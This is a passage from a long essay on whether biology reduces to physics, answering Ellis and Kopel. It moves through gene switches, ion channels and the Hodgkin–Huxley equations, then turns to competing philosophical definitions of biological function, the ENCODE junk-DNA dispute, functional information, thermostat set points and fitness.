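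Fitting *K*ₐ and *K*ᵢ to any of the other strains gave nearly the same values, so the success did not depend on which strain was chosen. The formula also implies that inducer, repressor number and binding strength affect the gene only through one combined energy, and all 216 measurements fell close to a single curve when the team plotted them against that energy. The Hill function, a standard curve that biologists fit to such data, can match one strain but cannot be used to predict the others, because its constants do not represent separate physical quantities.

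The test supports a derivation of the *form* of the switch, but the constants were measured in cells, not calculated from how the repressor's atoms attract IPTG. The experiment also simplified nature by using strains without the membrane pump that brings lactose and IPTG into the cell, so that the concentration inside would match the one outside. In ordinary *E. coli*, the lactose genes encode the pump, so switching them on brings in more inducer. The lac system is also unusually well understood. According to *Bifurcations and multistability in inducible three-gene toggle switch networks*, the regulation of more than about 60 percent of *E. coli*'s genes is still unknown.

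### Why this signal controls this gene

The formula works for any small molecule and any gene, so it does not explain why a relative of lactose controls the genes for digesting lactose. *Deciphering regulatory architectures of bacterial promoters from synthetic expression patterns* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the amino acid tryptophan turns on the Trp repressor, which shuts down the genes for making tryptophan. The cell therefore stops producing tryptophan when it already has plenty. Both arrangements save the cell effort, but statistical mechanics does not favor either of them.

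Monod emphasized that no chemical necessity links a signal to what it controls. For example, IPTG switches on the genes for the lactose enzymes in *E. coli* because it fits the repressor. The bacterium cannot digest IPTG and gains nothing from making the enzymes in response.

So Ellis is right that the laws of physics do not entail this particular rule. But on this evidence, he is wrong to claim that the arrangement of the molecules does not entail it either. The rule follows from the shape of the repressor, which determines which molecules it binds and how tightly, and the sequence of the DNA, which determines where the repressor sits. The bacterium's evolutionary history explains why cells have a repressor of that shape.

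### Channels that respond to voltage

Ellis and Kopel's main example is a different kind of switch, the voltage-gated ion channel. It is a protein with a pore through the cell's outer membrane. When the voltage across the membrane passes a certain level, the pore opens and ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) flow through. Nerve cells use these channels to send signals.

The two-state reasoning carries over, with voltage in place of the inducer. Suppose that the channel is either closed or open, that opening costs an energy *w*, and that a charge *q* in the protein moves outward across the membrane when it opens. If *V* is the voltage of the inside relative to the outside, the electric field supplies an energy *qV*. By Boltzmann's rule the ratio of open to closed channels is e^((*qV* − *w*)/*kT*), and the open fraction is

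*p* = 1/[1 + e^(−*q*(*V* − *V*₀)/*kT*)], with *V*₀ = *w*/*q*.

The threshold *V*₀ is the voltage at which half the channels are open, and the charge *q* determines how sharp the switch is. Near room temperature, *kT* divided by the charge of one proton is about 25 millivolts. If *q* is a single proton charge, raising the voltage from 25 millivolts below the threshold to 25 above it increases the open fraction from 27 to 73 percent. With six charges, the same change increases it from 0.25 to 99.75 percent, which is close to Ellis and Kopel's rule "if *V* > *V*₀, let ions flow, else not".

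### A pendulum of changing length

Ellis and Kopel have another argument, which does not depend on the form of the rule. The voltage across a channel constrains the ions by changing the shape of the pore they must pass through. Constraints in elementary mechanics are fixed, like the length of a pendulum's string, but in a cell they vary with time, controlled by events elsewhere in the organism. Ellis and Kopel conclude that the physics of the ions is incomplete without the higher level.

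They illustrate this with a pendulum whose string changes length. If *θ* is the angle of the string from the vertical, *L* its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the bob obeys

*L* d²*θ*/d*t*² + 2(d*L*/d*t*)(d*θ*/d*t*) + *g* sin *θ* = 0.

Solving this equation requires knowing how *L* changes as well as the bob's starting position and speed. A scientist could vary the length according to a plan. If a computer instead varied it whenever a detector registered a radioactive decay, the motion would be unpredictable even in principle.

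For any smooth schedule of lengths *L*(*t*), the equation still has exactly one solution for each starting position and speed, so Ellis and Kopel go too far when they say that the theorems guaranteeing a unique future no longer apply to such a system. But the schedule depends on whatever is pulling on the string, and the bob's own state doesn't determine it.

Suppose that the string runs over a small pulley and that a weight of mass *M* hangs from its other end. If the bob has mass *m* and friction is negligible, then

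(*M* + *m*) d²*L*/d*t*² = *mL*(d*θ*/d*t*)² + *mg* cos *θ* − *Mg*.

The equation for *θ* has not changed, but *L* is now one of the unknowns. The starting values of *θ*, *L* and their rates of change determine everything that follows. The constraint, like the voltage on a transistor's gate, looked like an outside influence only because the first description left out part of the system. A motor or a scientist's hand also consists of particles, and including it in the description likewise leaves no outside influence. With the radioactive source included, the laws give probabilities instead of a single future.

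The same reply applies to cells. The voltage across a channel comes from the ions on either side of the membrane, and those ions pass through the channel and its neighbors. Ellis mentions the heart, where pacemaker cells produce the electrical signal that opens and closes channels in other cells. The pacemaker circuit is, as he says, a property of the whole system, but it too is made of membranes, channels and ions.

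Widening the system's boundary can add a great many particles to the description, but not the higher levels that Ellis considers necessary for causal completeness. Ellis and Kopel point out that seeing a car crash changes which genes are active in a person's nerve cells as the memory forms. Predicting those changes from physics would require a system that includes the road and the light coming from it. A dictionary that took only the present state of one nerve cell as input could be used to identify which genes were active, but not to predict what would happen next.

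### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that treat the voltage and the channels of a nerve fiber together, so the voltage is no longer an outside constraint. They worked with the squid's giant axon, a fiber about half a millimeter thick that carries the animal's escape signal. They used electrodes inside the axon to hold the voltage at a series of fixed values and measured the currents at each one.

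Their main equation adds up the currents through a patch of membrane:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ).

*I* is the total current per unit area, and *V* is now the voltage measured from its resting value. The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor of capacitance *C*. The next two are the currents of potassium and sodium ions, and the last is a small leak current. Each *g* is the membrane's maximum conductance for that current. *V*ₖ, *V*ₙₐ and *V*ₗ are the voltages at which the respective currents would stop.

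The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates. A potassium channel behaves as if it had four gates that open independently, each with probability *n*, so all four are open with probability *n*⁴. A sodium channel has three gates that open when the voltage rises and one, *h*, that closes. Each gate follows an equation of the form

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*,

where *α* is the rate at which closed gates open and *β* the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose formulas for them that fitted their measurements. For the potassium gate, in thousandths of a second and millivolts,

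*α* = 0.01(10 − *V*)/(e^((10 − *V*)/10) − 1) and *β* = 0.125 e^(−*V*/80).

According to the fitted formulas, raising the voltage by 50 millivolts and holding it there increases the fraction of sodium channels with all three opening gates open from about 0.00015 to 0.77. These gates adjust with a time constant of about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 for the closing gate and about 2.1 for the potassium gates. When the voltage is free to change, sodium therefore rushes in first and drives the voltage up further, which opens more sodium channels. Then those channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back, completing the impulse.

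A small disturbance dies away, but a larger one sets off a full impulse. This branching behavior comes from ordinary differential equations in which every starting state has exactly one future.

A gate with only two states should have a ratio *α*/*β* that grows exponentially with voltage, at a rate set by the charge that moves. The fitted formulas roughly match this pattern, but the charge they correspond to for each potassium gate falls from about 1.2 proton charges over the first 50 millivolts above rest to about 0.7 over the next 50. The two-state model is therefore an approximation here, and physiologists now describe channels with more than two states.

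Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their constants to membranes whose voltage they controlled, so that no impulse could travel along them. They then used the equations to predict how fast an impulse would move along a free axon. In a wave that keeps its shape, the voltage at one point repeats a moment later at the next, so the current spreading along an axon of radius *a* can be written as

*I* = (*a*/2*rs*²) d²*V*/d*t*²,

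where *r* is the electrical resistivity of the fluid inside and *s* is the speed. Substituting this into the main equation leaves *s* as the only unknown. For nearly every trial value the calculated voltage runs off toward infinity, and Huxley, working with a hand-cranked calculator, looked for the value at which it returned to rest. The result was 18.8 meters per second at 18.5°C. The measured speed was 21.2, so the prediction was about 11 percent too low.

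### Whether physics can fix the constants

In *On the Difference between Physics and Biology*, Ellis and Kopel (2017) use these equations as evidence against reduction. They cite the mathematician Alwyn Scott's claim that neither the equations nor their constants follow from the standard model of particle physics, or from Maxwell's and Newton's laws. Ellis later went further, arguing that if the equations' constants came from the bottom up, the fundamental constants of physics would determine them. Since the fundamental constants do not, he concluded, this "proves" strong emergence.

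But a physical derivation may use facts about a particular object as well as the laws. Ellis and Kopel's own example is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface, which is not a universal constant because it depends on the Earth's mass *M* and radius *R* through *g* = *GM*/*R*². With the measured mass and radius, the formula gives 9.8 meters per second squared. Nobody could calculate that number from the fundamental constants alone, but this isn't taken as proof that falling is strongly emergent. Ellis and Kopel also write that the constants of the axon follow from the structure of its membrane and the size and shape of its channels. They therefore accept that the constants have a physical basis, and the disagreement is about whether a derivation may start from that structure.

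Whether physicists can carry out the derivation is a separate matter, and the answer differs from one constant to another.

| Constant | Value used in 1952 | Physical facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 1 microfarad per square centimeter | Thickness and material of the membrane |
| *V*ₙₐ − *V*ₖ | 127 millivolts | Temperature and ion concentrations on both sides |
| *g*ₖ | 36 millisiemens per square centimeter | Conductance of one channel and number of channels |
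| *α* and *β* | Fitted functions of voltage | How the channel protein moves in an electric field |

A cell membrane's capacitance is easy to calculate with the textbook formula for a capacitor. The membrane's oily core is roughly 2.5 nanometers thick and has an electrical permittivity about 2.2 times that of empty space, which gives 0.8 microfarads per square centimeter.

The voltages follow from thermodynamics. The net flow of ions stops when the electrical force offsets their tendency to spread out, at a voltage of (*kT*/*e*) ln(outside concentration/inside concentration), where *e* is the proton charge. The potassium concentration inside a squid axon is about 20 times that in the seawater or blood around it, and the sodium concentration is about a ninth. At 6.3°C, the temperature for which Hodgkin and Huxley gave their rates, the potassium and sodium voltages should therefore differ by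 about 125 millivolts. The difference in their equations is 127 millivolts.

The membrane's maximum conductance per unit area is the conductance of one channel times the number of channels in that area. If a potassium channel conducts 12 picosiemens, a realistic figure, the squid's membrane needs about 30 of them per square micrometer. The channel's structure can explain the conductance of one channel but not the number of channels, which depends on how many the cell has made and put into its membrane.

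To calculate the conductance of a single channel or the rates of its gates from its structure, researchers simulate the motion of every atom in the protein, the membrane and the nearby water. In 2012 Morten Jensen, David Shaw and colleagues used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate a potassium channel closing and opening in response to voltage. When they reversed the voltage, the pore lost its water and stopped conducting, and then the charged parts of the protein moved inward by about 1.5 nanometers. The simulation contained only forces between atoms and an applied field, with no "if, then" rule programmed in. But the researchers used voltages much stronger than those in a nerve, because at ordinary voltages the movement would have taken too long to simulate. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps.

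The currents were less accurate. In 2013 the same group reported that potassium ions passed through the simulated channel much more slowly than through a real one at ordinary voltages. Small errors in the energy barrier an ion must cross have a large effect on the current, because the probability of crossing is proportional to e^(−barrier/*kT*). Overestimating the barrier by 2.3 *kT* makes the current ten times too small. One suspected cause was that the simulations gave each atom a fixed charge, whereas the electrons around a real ion shift and weaken its pull. In 2025 Bert de Groot's group reduced the charges to imitate this effect and obtained currents much closer to the measured ones.

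None of these simulations produced Hodgkin and Huxley's functions *α* and *β* at the voltages of a working nerve. They were also not purely bottom-up, because they used experimentally determined protein structures and force formulas that chemists had adjusted partly to match experiments. Scott's claim therefore still describes much of current practice for the gating rates. It has lost support as a claim about what is possible in principle, because the remaining errors come from approximate forces and limited computing time, and they have shrunk as both improved. Ellis himself writes that modeling these shape changes in detail requires quantum chemistry, which is a physical method.

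A full account of the constants also has to explain why the squid has this channel. Replacing one of the charged amino acids in the channel's voltage sensor changes how many channels are open at each voltage. In principle, physics can be used to calculate this relationship for either protein, but the calculations do not show which protein a squid will have.

Explaining the density of sodium channels in the squid's axon takes both physics and natural selection. More channels let in more current, which speeds up the impulse. But each channel also carries charges that have to move before it opens, and these add to the membrane's capacitance, which slows the impulse. Hodgkin calculated in 1975 that the impulse is fastest at a certain channel density, and that the squid's axon is near it. The physics of the membrane explains why there is a maximum speed. The squid's axon is near that maximum because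 a faster impulse helps a squid escape, and squid that escape leave more offspring.

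## What a biological part is for

An adult human heart at rest pumps about five liters of blood a minute, using roughly one watt of mechanical power. It also makes two sounds with each beat as its valves close. A physicist could calculate both effects from the same microstate, but biologists call only the pumping the heart's function. Hartwell and colleagues, on whom Ellis relies, held that the notion of function separates biology from the other natural sciences. Luu and Meißner cautioned that a word like "purpose" can be precise at one level and ill-defined at another. Philosophers have offered at least three fairly precise definitions of function, and a dictionary would need different physical facts for each.

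### What a part contributes

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) ties a part's function to what it contributes to the system containing it. On an assembly line, for example, a worker's function is whatever we cite about that worker to explain how the line makes its product. In general, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis of how *s* does *G*, if *x* can do *F* and the analysis correctly explains *G* partly by that ability. The heart's function is to pump, relative to the usual analysis of how the circulation transports oxygen, food and waste.

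Cummins saw that this definition might make producing sounds a function of the heart after all. Every part of the circulatory system makes some noise, and the heart contributes the throb, so relative to an analysis of "circulatory noise" the heart functions as a noise-maker. He answered that such an analysis has little point. Analyzing a system is worthwhile, he argued, when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the organization of the parts explains most of what the system can do. He conceded that this is a matter of degree, which "may be philosophically disappointing".

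We cannot determine from an object's physical state which of its abilities to analyze. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, illustrates this with a washing machine, which cleans clothes, warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard. Even after we choose to analyze the cleaning, we have to specify which inputs and conditions count. Hot water poured in from a bucket was a normal input for a 1920s washer but isn't for a modern one.

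A dictionary entry for causal-role function therefore requires the present state, a chosen ability, and a range of inputs and conditions. Once these are fixed, physics determines what a part contributes to that ability. For example, one could simulate the body with and without a beating heart and see whether oxygen still reaches the muscles. Choosing an ability is like choosing a frame of reference for a velocity, except that physics has no rule for converting between choices.

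Cummins's definition is also very permissive. As Millikan notes, it gives clouds the function of producing rain in the water cycle. And it does not allow for malfunction. A heart that has stopped cannot pump, so by this definition pumping is not its function and the heart is not malfunctioning.

Defenders usually reply that a stopped heart malfunctions because it cannot do what other hearts typically do. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, objects that if every heart stopped at the same time, none would then be malfunctioning. To avoid this, "typically" has to refer to what hearts have done over a long stretch of the past. Garson finds a similar appeal to history in the proposal that a function is whatever tends to help an animal survive in its natural habitat. If the Arctic ice melted suddenly, it would still count as the polar bear's natural habitat for a while,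 apparently because the species has recently lived there. So a dictionary can do without history only if it gives up the concept of malfunction, at least in the sense that biologists and doctors use.

### Why the part is there

Another tradition defines a part's function by its history. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of *X* is *Z* if *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* is a result of *X*'s being there. Pumping is the heart's function because hearts exist because they pump, not because they make sounds.

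This formula is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before fixing it. The leak is still there because its fumes knocked the scientist out, so it fits the formula, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Later versions exclude this case by requiring a lineage of copies. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) argues that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it.

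Millikan's definition of a "proper function" has three main conditions. The item must be a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier items. Some effect of those earlier items must have helped the lineage continue. Finally, the lineage must have continued because items with the trait had that effect and rivals without it did not. She includes the comparison with rivals because the stages of any repeating cycle would meet the first two conditions. Items too malformed to work can still have a proper function, so a deaf ear has the function of hearing. She does not offer this as an account of what biologists mean by "function", and she accepts Cummins's notion as equally legitimate for explaining how a body works.

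Cummins denied that a trait's effects can explain why it is there. He argued that an animal has a heart because of its genes, and that the genes arose by mutation. Millikan replied that nothing has a single cause. If an ancestor survived because its heart pumped blood, that pumping is one of the reasons its descendant, and therefore the descendant's heart, exists.

### Two identical hearts

Suppose one heart grew in a person's chest and another, identical atom for atom, formed by chance. Both can pump, but on the selected-effect account pumping is the function only of the heart that grew. The chance heart has no function because it has no ancestors.

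Kitcher's fruit fly gene, made by chance, raised the same problem. A map from present microstates to functions would have to give both hearts the same function, so on this account no such map exists, however long its definition. Function therefore does not meet even the weakest of the three demands, which is that present microstates determine it.

Including more of the surroundings helps in practice, because DNA, relatives and fossils preserve traces of the past. But these traces could mislead. Garson discusses a thought experiment by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter about a world like ours that came into existence five minutes ago. They thought its hearts would still have functions and counted this against the selected-effect account. In classical mechanics, though, the laws run backward as well as forward, so the exact state of an isolated world fixes its entire past, provided the laws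 have always held. One could then work out the history from the state of the whole world, and the functions from that history. The state of a heart or an animal alone is not enough, because neither is isolated.

A map from physical histories to functions doesn't have this problem. If two worlds have the same physical history, the same organisms lived, copied their genes and died in both, so hearts have the same function in both. Ellis lists biology's "ineliminable historical element" among his reasons for calling it strongly emergent, but a history of this kind is a sequence of physical states. Geologists also classify some things by their history. A stone is a meteorite only if it fell from space, so a perfect replica made in a laboratory is not one, but we don't conclude from this that meteorites are beyond physics.

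A drawback of the selected-effect account is that a useful new trait has no function at first. Garson's example is a mutation that makes a flour beetle resistant to a pesticide. Bigelow and Pargetter find it natural to say that the mutation has a function as soon as it protects a beetle. Garson considers the first benefit a lucky accident.

### Parts that maintain each other

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, want to keep Wright's idea that a function explains why a part exists, but without appealing to evolutionary history. The heart pumps blood that keeps the body's cells alive, and those cells build and repair the heart. On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organization of a system, if that organization produces the part, and if the system consists of distinct parts that contribute in different ways.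 A candle flame maintains itself by melting and vaporizing the wax that it burns, but it has no such distinct parts. The heart's sounds have no function on this account because the body would maintain a silent heart just as well.

A physicist could look for such loops by simulation, removing each part *x* in turn and drawing an arrow from *x* to any part *y* that decays within a set time. A part belongs to a loop if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. The physicist can define this test without referring to ancestors or anyone's interests, but has to decide what counts as one part, how long to wait and how much decay matters.

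Defining function by a part's role in a self-maintaining loop may include too many things. In the water cycle, for example, the sea feeds the clouds, the clouds feed the rivers and the rivers feed the sea. In 2015 Maël Montévil and Mossio excluded such cycles by counting only constraints, which are structures that guide a process without being used up in it. A heart counts because it moves blood without being used up, but a cloud doesn't because it turns into rain. Milk raises the opposite problem, because it maintains the offspring and not the mother who makes it. Milk glands therefore have a function only if the loop runs through more than one generation.

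In this account, a heart formed by chance and placed in a living body would have no function at first, because no body had produced it. It would acquire one as the body replaced the heart's worn-out molecules. The dictionary would need the state of the whole organism and a record of perhaps weeks or months, rather than the millions of years the selected-effect account requires.

### How much of the human genome has a function

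In 2012 geneticists had a public dispute that depended on these definitions. ENCODE, a consortium of more than 400 scientists, had searched 147 types of human cell for signs of biochemical activity along the DNA. The signs included copying into RNA, binding by proteins and chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around. The consortium reported that it could assign "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome, and many newspapers said this disproved the idea of "junk DNA".

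The result depends heavily on what counts as a sign of function.

| Criterion | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| Any of ENCODE's signs in at least one cell type | 80.4% |
| Copied into long RNA molecules | 62% |
| Loosely packed, so that proteins can reach it | 15.2% |
| In a region where a regulatory protein binds | 8.1% |
| Preserved by selection (2014 estimate) | 8.2% |
| Preserved by selection (2023 estimate) | 10.7% |
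| Codes for protein | 1–1.5% |

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and colleagues accused ENCODE of confusing causal roles with selected effects. By the same reasoning, they wrote, the heart would have the function of adding 300 grams to a person's weight. They also described two stretches of DNA with the same sequence, TATAAA. Selection has preserved one of them because a regulatory protein binds to it and switches on a gene. The other arose by chance mutation, and the protein's binding there has no effect on the organism. The chemistry of the binding is the same, but only the preserved stretch has a selected-effect function. This is the same situation as the two hearts, and it probably occurs thousands of times in every genome.

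Geneticists compare species to estimate the share of DNA that selection preserves. DNA that does nothing collects mutations at a steady rate. If a useless position changes ten times on average along the branches that connect a group of mammals, the chance that it never changes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Long runs of unchanged positions therefore indicate that harmful mutations occurred there and died out. Chris Rands, Gerton Lunter and colleagues produced the 2014 estimate in the table with a related method based on the distances between insertions and deletions. The 2023 estimate came from the genomes of 240 mammals.

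These figures are probably somewhat low, because the comparison can miss DNA that became useful only recently and spacer DNA, where the length matters but the sequence doesn't. Graur therefore looked for an upper limit. A child has about 70 mutations that neither parent had. Suppose one in ten of those that land in functional DNA is harmful. If 80 percent of the genome is functional, each child acquires an average of 5.6 harmful mutations. If each mutation lowers survival independently, in the long run a fraction e⁻⁵·⁶ of children survive to reproduce, and each couple needs about 540 children to keep the population steady. If 10 percent is functional, four children are enough. In 2017 Graur put the limit at 25 percent. The exact limit is uncertain, because one death can remove many harmful mutations at once if selection acts mainly on people who carry unusually many. But 80 percent would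 be plausible only under a very different model of selection.

In 2014 leading members of ENCODE wrote that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence each capture something different, and declined to endorse a single percentage.

Neither side had a good measurement of how active DNA is when it has no function. In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy proposed measuring this by putting random DNA into human cells. Two studies in 2024 came close to that experiment. Brendan Camellato, Jef Boeke and colleagues took a stretch of about 101,000 bases around a human gene and synthesized it backward. The reversed DNA has the same proportions of the four bases and the same repeats, but the cell can no longer read the signals in it. It was active along most of its length in yeast but completely silent in mouse embryonic stem cells, which packed it away with chemical marks typical of inactive DNA.

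The other team, Ishika Luthra, Carl de Boer and colleagues, found that when yeast cells contain DNA that did not evolve in yeast, they copy more than 99 percent of its bases into RNA. For human cells, the team used a computer model, which predicted that random DNA would often carry the same chemical marks that ENCODE had counted. Very strong activity was rare in random DNA in both species.

In yeast, then, a cell copying some DNA into RNA is almost no evidence that the DNA has a selected function. The case of mammals is less clear. The DNA tested in mouse cells was inactive, which suggests that activity in those cells is stronger evidence of function. This slightly supports ENCODE, but the result comes from one stretch of DNA in one type of cell. The prediction for human cells suggests the opposite, but the model was trained on natural DNA and could be wrong about random sequences.

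### Counting the sequences that work

The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure of function in 2003 that avoids both history and the organism. Choose a task, such as binding a particular molecule, and a minimum level of performance *E*. Let *F*(*E*) be the fraction of all possible sequences that perform at least that well. The functional information is

*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*).

If half of all sequences can do the task, it takes one bit. If one in 1,024 can, it takes ten.

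Anthony Keefe and Szostak had already measured such a fraction in 2001. They made about 6 × 10¹² different proteins, each with 80 amino acids in random order and each attached to the RNA that encoded it. They washed the proteins over a surface that carried ATP, the molecule that cells use to transfer energy, kept those that stuck, copied their RNA and repeated the process. Four unrelated families of ATP-binding proteins emerged. Allowing for losses along the way, they estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins of this length binds ATP, which gives

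*I* = log₂ 10¹¹ = 36.5 bits.

Specifying one exact sequence of 80 amino acids takes 80 × log₂ 20, or 346 bits. Binding ATP requires only about a tenth of that information, because a vast number of different proteins can do it.

The figure rises with performance. In 2004 James Carothers, Szostak and colleagues compared 11 RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP. They found that binding ten times as tightly requires about ten more bits, so molecules that bind this tightly are about a thousand times rarer.

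Functional information has a one-line physical definition, and a chemist can estimate it by sampling. Two identical molecules always have the same value for the same task. But someone has to choose the task, just as someone has to choose the ability in Cummins's account. A protein has separate values for binding ATP, dissolving in water and sticking to glass, and the formula doesn't identify which of these the protein is *for*. In Keefe and Szostak's experiment, the proteins' history does identify it. These proteins multiplied over several rounds because they bound ATP and competing proteins did not, so ATP binding arguably meets Millikan's conditions for a proper function, even though no organism ever used them.

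### A proposed law of increasing functional information

In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and seven colleagues proposed a new law of nature, under which a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They meant the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. Stars build heavier elements out of lighter ones, and minerals have diversified from about 20 known kinds in the earliest solar system to almost 6,000 on Earth today.

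In simple cases the law follows from the definition. If we start with a large random sample of sequences and discard the worse-performing half in every round, the survivors after *n* rounds belong to the best 1/2ⁿ of the sample, so even the worst of them has about *n* bits of functional information. Each round adds one bit by arithmetic alone, whatever the sequences are made of and whatever the task is, so the increase requires no new law. Without new variants, the increase stops when the sample runs out, so Keefe and Szostak's library could be expected to reach about 42 bits at most.

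With mutation, functional information can keep increasing, but this is no longer guaranteed, because copying errors may destroy good sequences as fast as selection favors them. Whether it increases also depends on which function is measured. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group copied a virus's RNA through a series of test tubes, keeping whatever copied fastest. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length and could no longer infect bacteria. Its functional information for rapid copying had increased, while that for infection had fallen to zero.

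The ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in a 2024 letter that evolution is not driven toward greater information and complexity. This need not refute the proposed law, which concerns only the functions under selection, but that restriction means it predicts much less than its examples suggest. The law is also hard to test in the cases that would matter most, because nobody has calculated the functional information of a star or a living cell.

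Wong and colleagues try to say what counts as a function without relying on biology. Their most basic kind of selection is for persistence, so a stable mineral "works" better than one that falls apart. For minerals, this physical criterion adds little to thermodynamics, which already predicts which arrangements of atoms last. For organisms, it has the same problem that Kolchinsky and Wolpert had with low entropy as a measure of survival, since a frozen bird can last a long time even though it is dead.

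### Goals in feedback loops

Some machines appear to have goals without having evolved. Ellis describes a thermostat that turns on the heater when a room is colder than a chosen temperature. Bodies control their temperature, blood pressure and salt levels with similar feedback loops. Ellis calls the chosen temperature an irreducible higher-level variable. He argues that it controls the motion of billions of air molecules but can't be obtained by averaging over particles, and that it has no effect if the loop is cut. Disconnecting the sensor or reversing its wires changes the outcome even though the components stay the same.

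But the chosen temperature, or set point, is a physical state of the thermostat. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact when it has moved far enough. If the strip just touches the contact at a temperature *T*₁ and its tip moves a distance *b* for each degree of warming, a contact that a spring holds against the strip until the tip has moved a distance *d* opens at

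*T*(set) = *T*₁ + *d*/*b*.

Turning the dial moves a screw that changes *d*. With *b* equal to 0.1 millimeters per degree, a change of 0.3 millimeters raises the set point by three degrees. The goal is a length inside the device, and it is as much a part of the microstate as the position of any molecule in the room. The wiring is also part of the microstate, since reversing two wires changes which atoms touch which.

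A digital thermostat has no metal strip and stores its set point as electric charges, but we can still define the set point of both devices as the room temperature at which the heater's current switches between on and off. This definition contains only physical terms, and we can apply it by calculating what the device would do at each temperature. Ellis is right that averaging over particles would not produce this definition, but a dictionary can include definitions that are not averages.

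It is harder to say whether a set point amounts to a goal. A marble in a bowl also returns to the same place after a push, and nobody says it has a goal. Mossio and colleagues cite Mark Bedau's objection that the usual feedback criteria cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from those that merely settle into equilibrium. One could exclude the marble by adding a physical condition, for instance that a weak signal must control a separate, stronger source of energy, as the thermostat's contact controls the heater.

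It would not separate a working regulator from a faulty one. If the screw in a thermostat slips so that the room settles at 30°C while the dial reads 20, the thermostat still regulates as reliably as before, but at a new set point. To call it broken, we have to refer to the people who made it or use it. Fever poses the same problem without a designer. During an infection, chemical signals change the activity of nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The body then begins to defend a temperature of perhaps 39°C, so a feverish person at 38°C shivers to get warmer. The present state of those nerve cells fixes the temperature the body defends. On the selected-effect account, whether the fever is a defense or a malfunction depends on whether ancestors who ran fevers survived infections more often than those who did not.

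## Fitness and natural selection

On the selected-effect account, a heart or a fever has a function only because natural selection favored it in the past. A physical definition of function in this sense needs a physical definition of selection, and selection depends on differences in fitness. Ellis denies that physics can account for fitness, writing that a fitness landscape "cannot be derived even in principle from the underlying physics" by a deduction that uses only physical concepts.

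### Fitness and its consequences

Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring tend to inherit those differences. An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which may differ from the actual number. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor may have more children but was not fitter.

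For microbes that keep dividing, biologists usually measure fitness by growth rate. Suppose a culture contains *A* cells of one type and *B* cells of another, and the first type's growth rate is higher by *s*. Both types grow exponentially, so ln(*A*/*B*) rises by *s* per unit of time. The first type's share of the population, *p*, then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *sp*(1 − *p*).

A type with a growth-rate advantage of 0.01 per hour goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 38 days. The equation follows from the arithmetic of growth, so it applies equally to bacteria, self-copying computer programs and bank accounts with different interest rates.

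In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober called a statement like this a consequence law, because it describes the effects of a difference in fitness, whatever its cause. Source laws describe how the physical features of organisms and their surroundings make some organisms fitter than others. Consequence laws can be derived from mathematics alone, so the dispute with Ellis is about source laws.

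### No property that all fit organisms share

In 1978 Rosenberg argued that the physical facts about an organism and its environment determine its fitness, so two organisms could not differ in fitness without some physical difference between them or their surroundings. Sober agreed, but neither expected to find a physical property common to all fit organisms. A zebra may be fit because it runs fast and a cactus because it stores water, which is of little use in a swamp. On this view fitness is physically determined, but defining it by its causes would require an endless list of alternatives.

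Fitness can be defined more briefly by its effects. Running fast and storing water both raise the expected number of offspring, and one can count offspring without knowing which traits produced them. A physicist could start from the state of an organism and its environment, calculate how they change over time, and count the copies. This would require a physical test for what counts as a copy, like the one researchers built for self-copying programs.

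Deriving fitness from physics would also require a choice about the environment. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before either has children. If the starting state includes the thunderstorm in full detail, the laws predict the lightning, and the expected number of children for the twin it kills is zero. To count the twins as equally fit, one has to average over the different weather and other circumstances they might have met. The microstate doesn't determine which circumstances belong in the average. Biologists choose them, depending on whether they want to explain one bad season or a trend over centuries, and physics then determines the expected number of children.

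Rosenberg later went further in *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006), arguing that the principle of natural selection, roughly that fitter types will probably leave more descendants, is itself a basic law of physical science. On his account, it governed molecules before there were cells, and it follows from no other law. Biology's central law would then need no reduction, because it would already belong to physics and chemistry. But for two kinds of molecule that copy themselves, the principle follows from their reaction rates through the equation for *p*. Sober regards many general statements of this sort as mathematical truths. Rosenberg, a firm physicalist, did not claim that the principle is basic in the sense of making molecules move in ways that other laws do not predict, which would be strong emergence of the kind Carroll and Parola describe.

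### Bacteria competing for lactose

Daniel Dykhuizen, Antony Dean and Daniel Hartl looked for a source law in *E. coli*. They grew the bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at the same constant rate. Lactose was the nutrient in short supply, so a strain that used it better would gradually displace its competitor.

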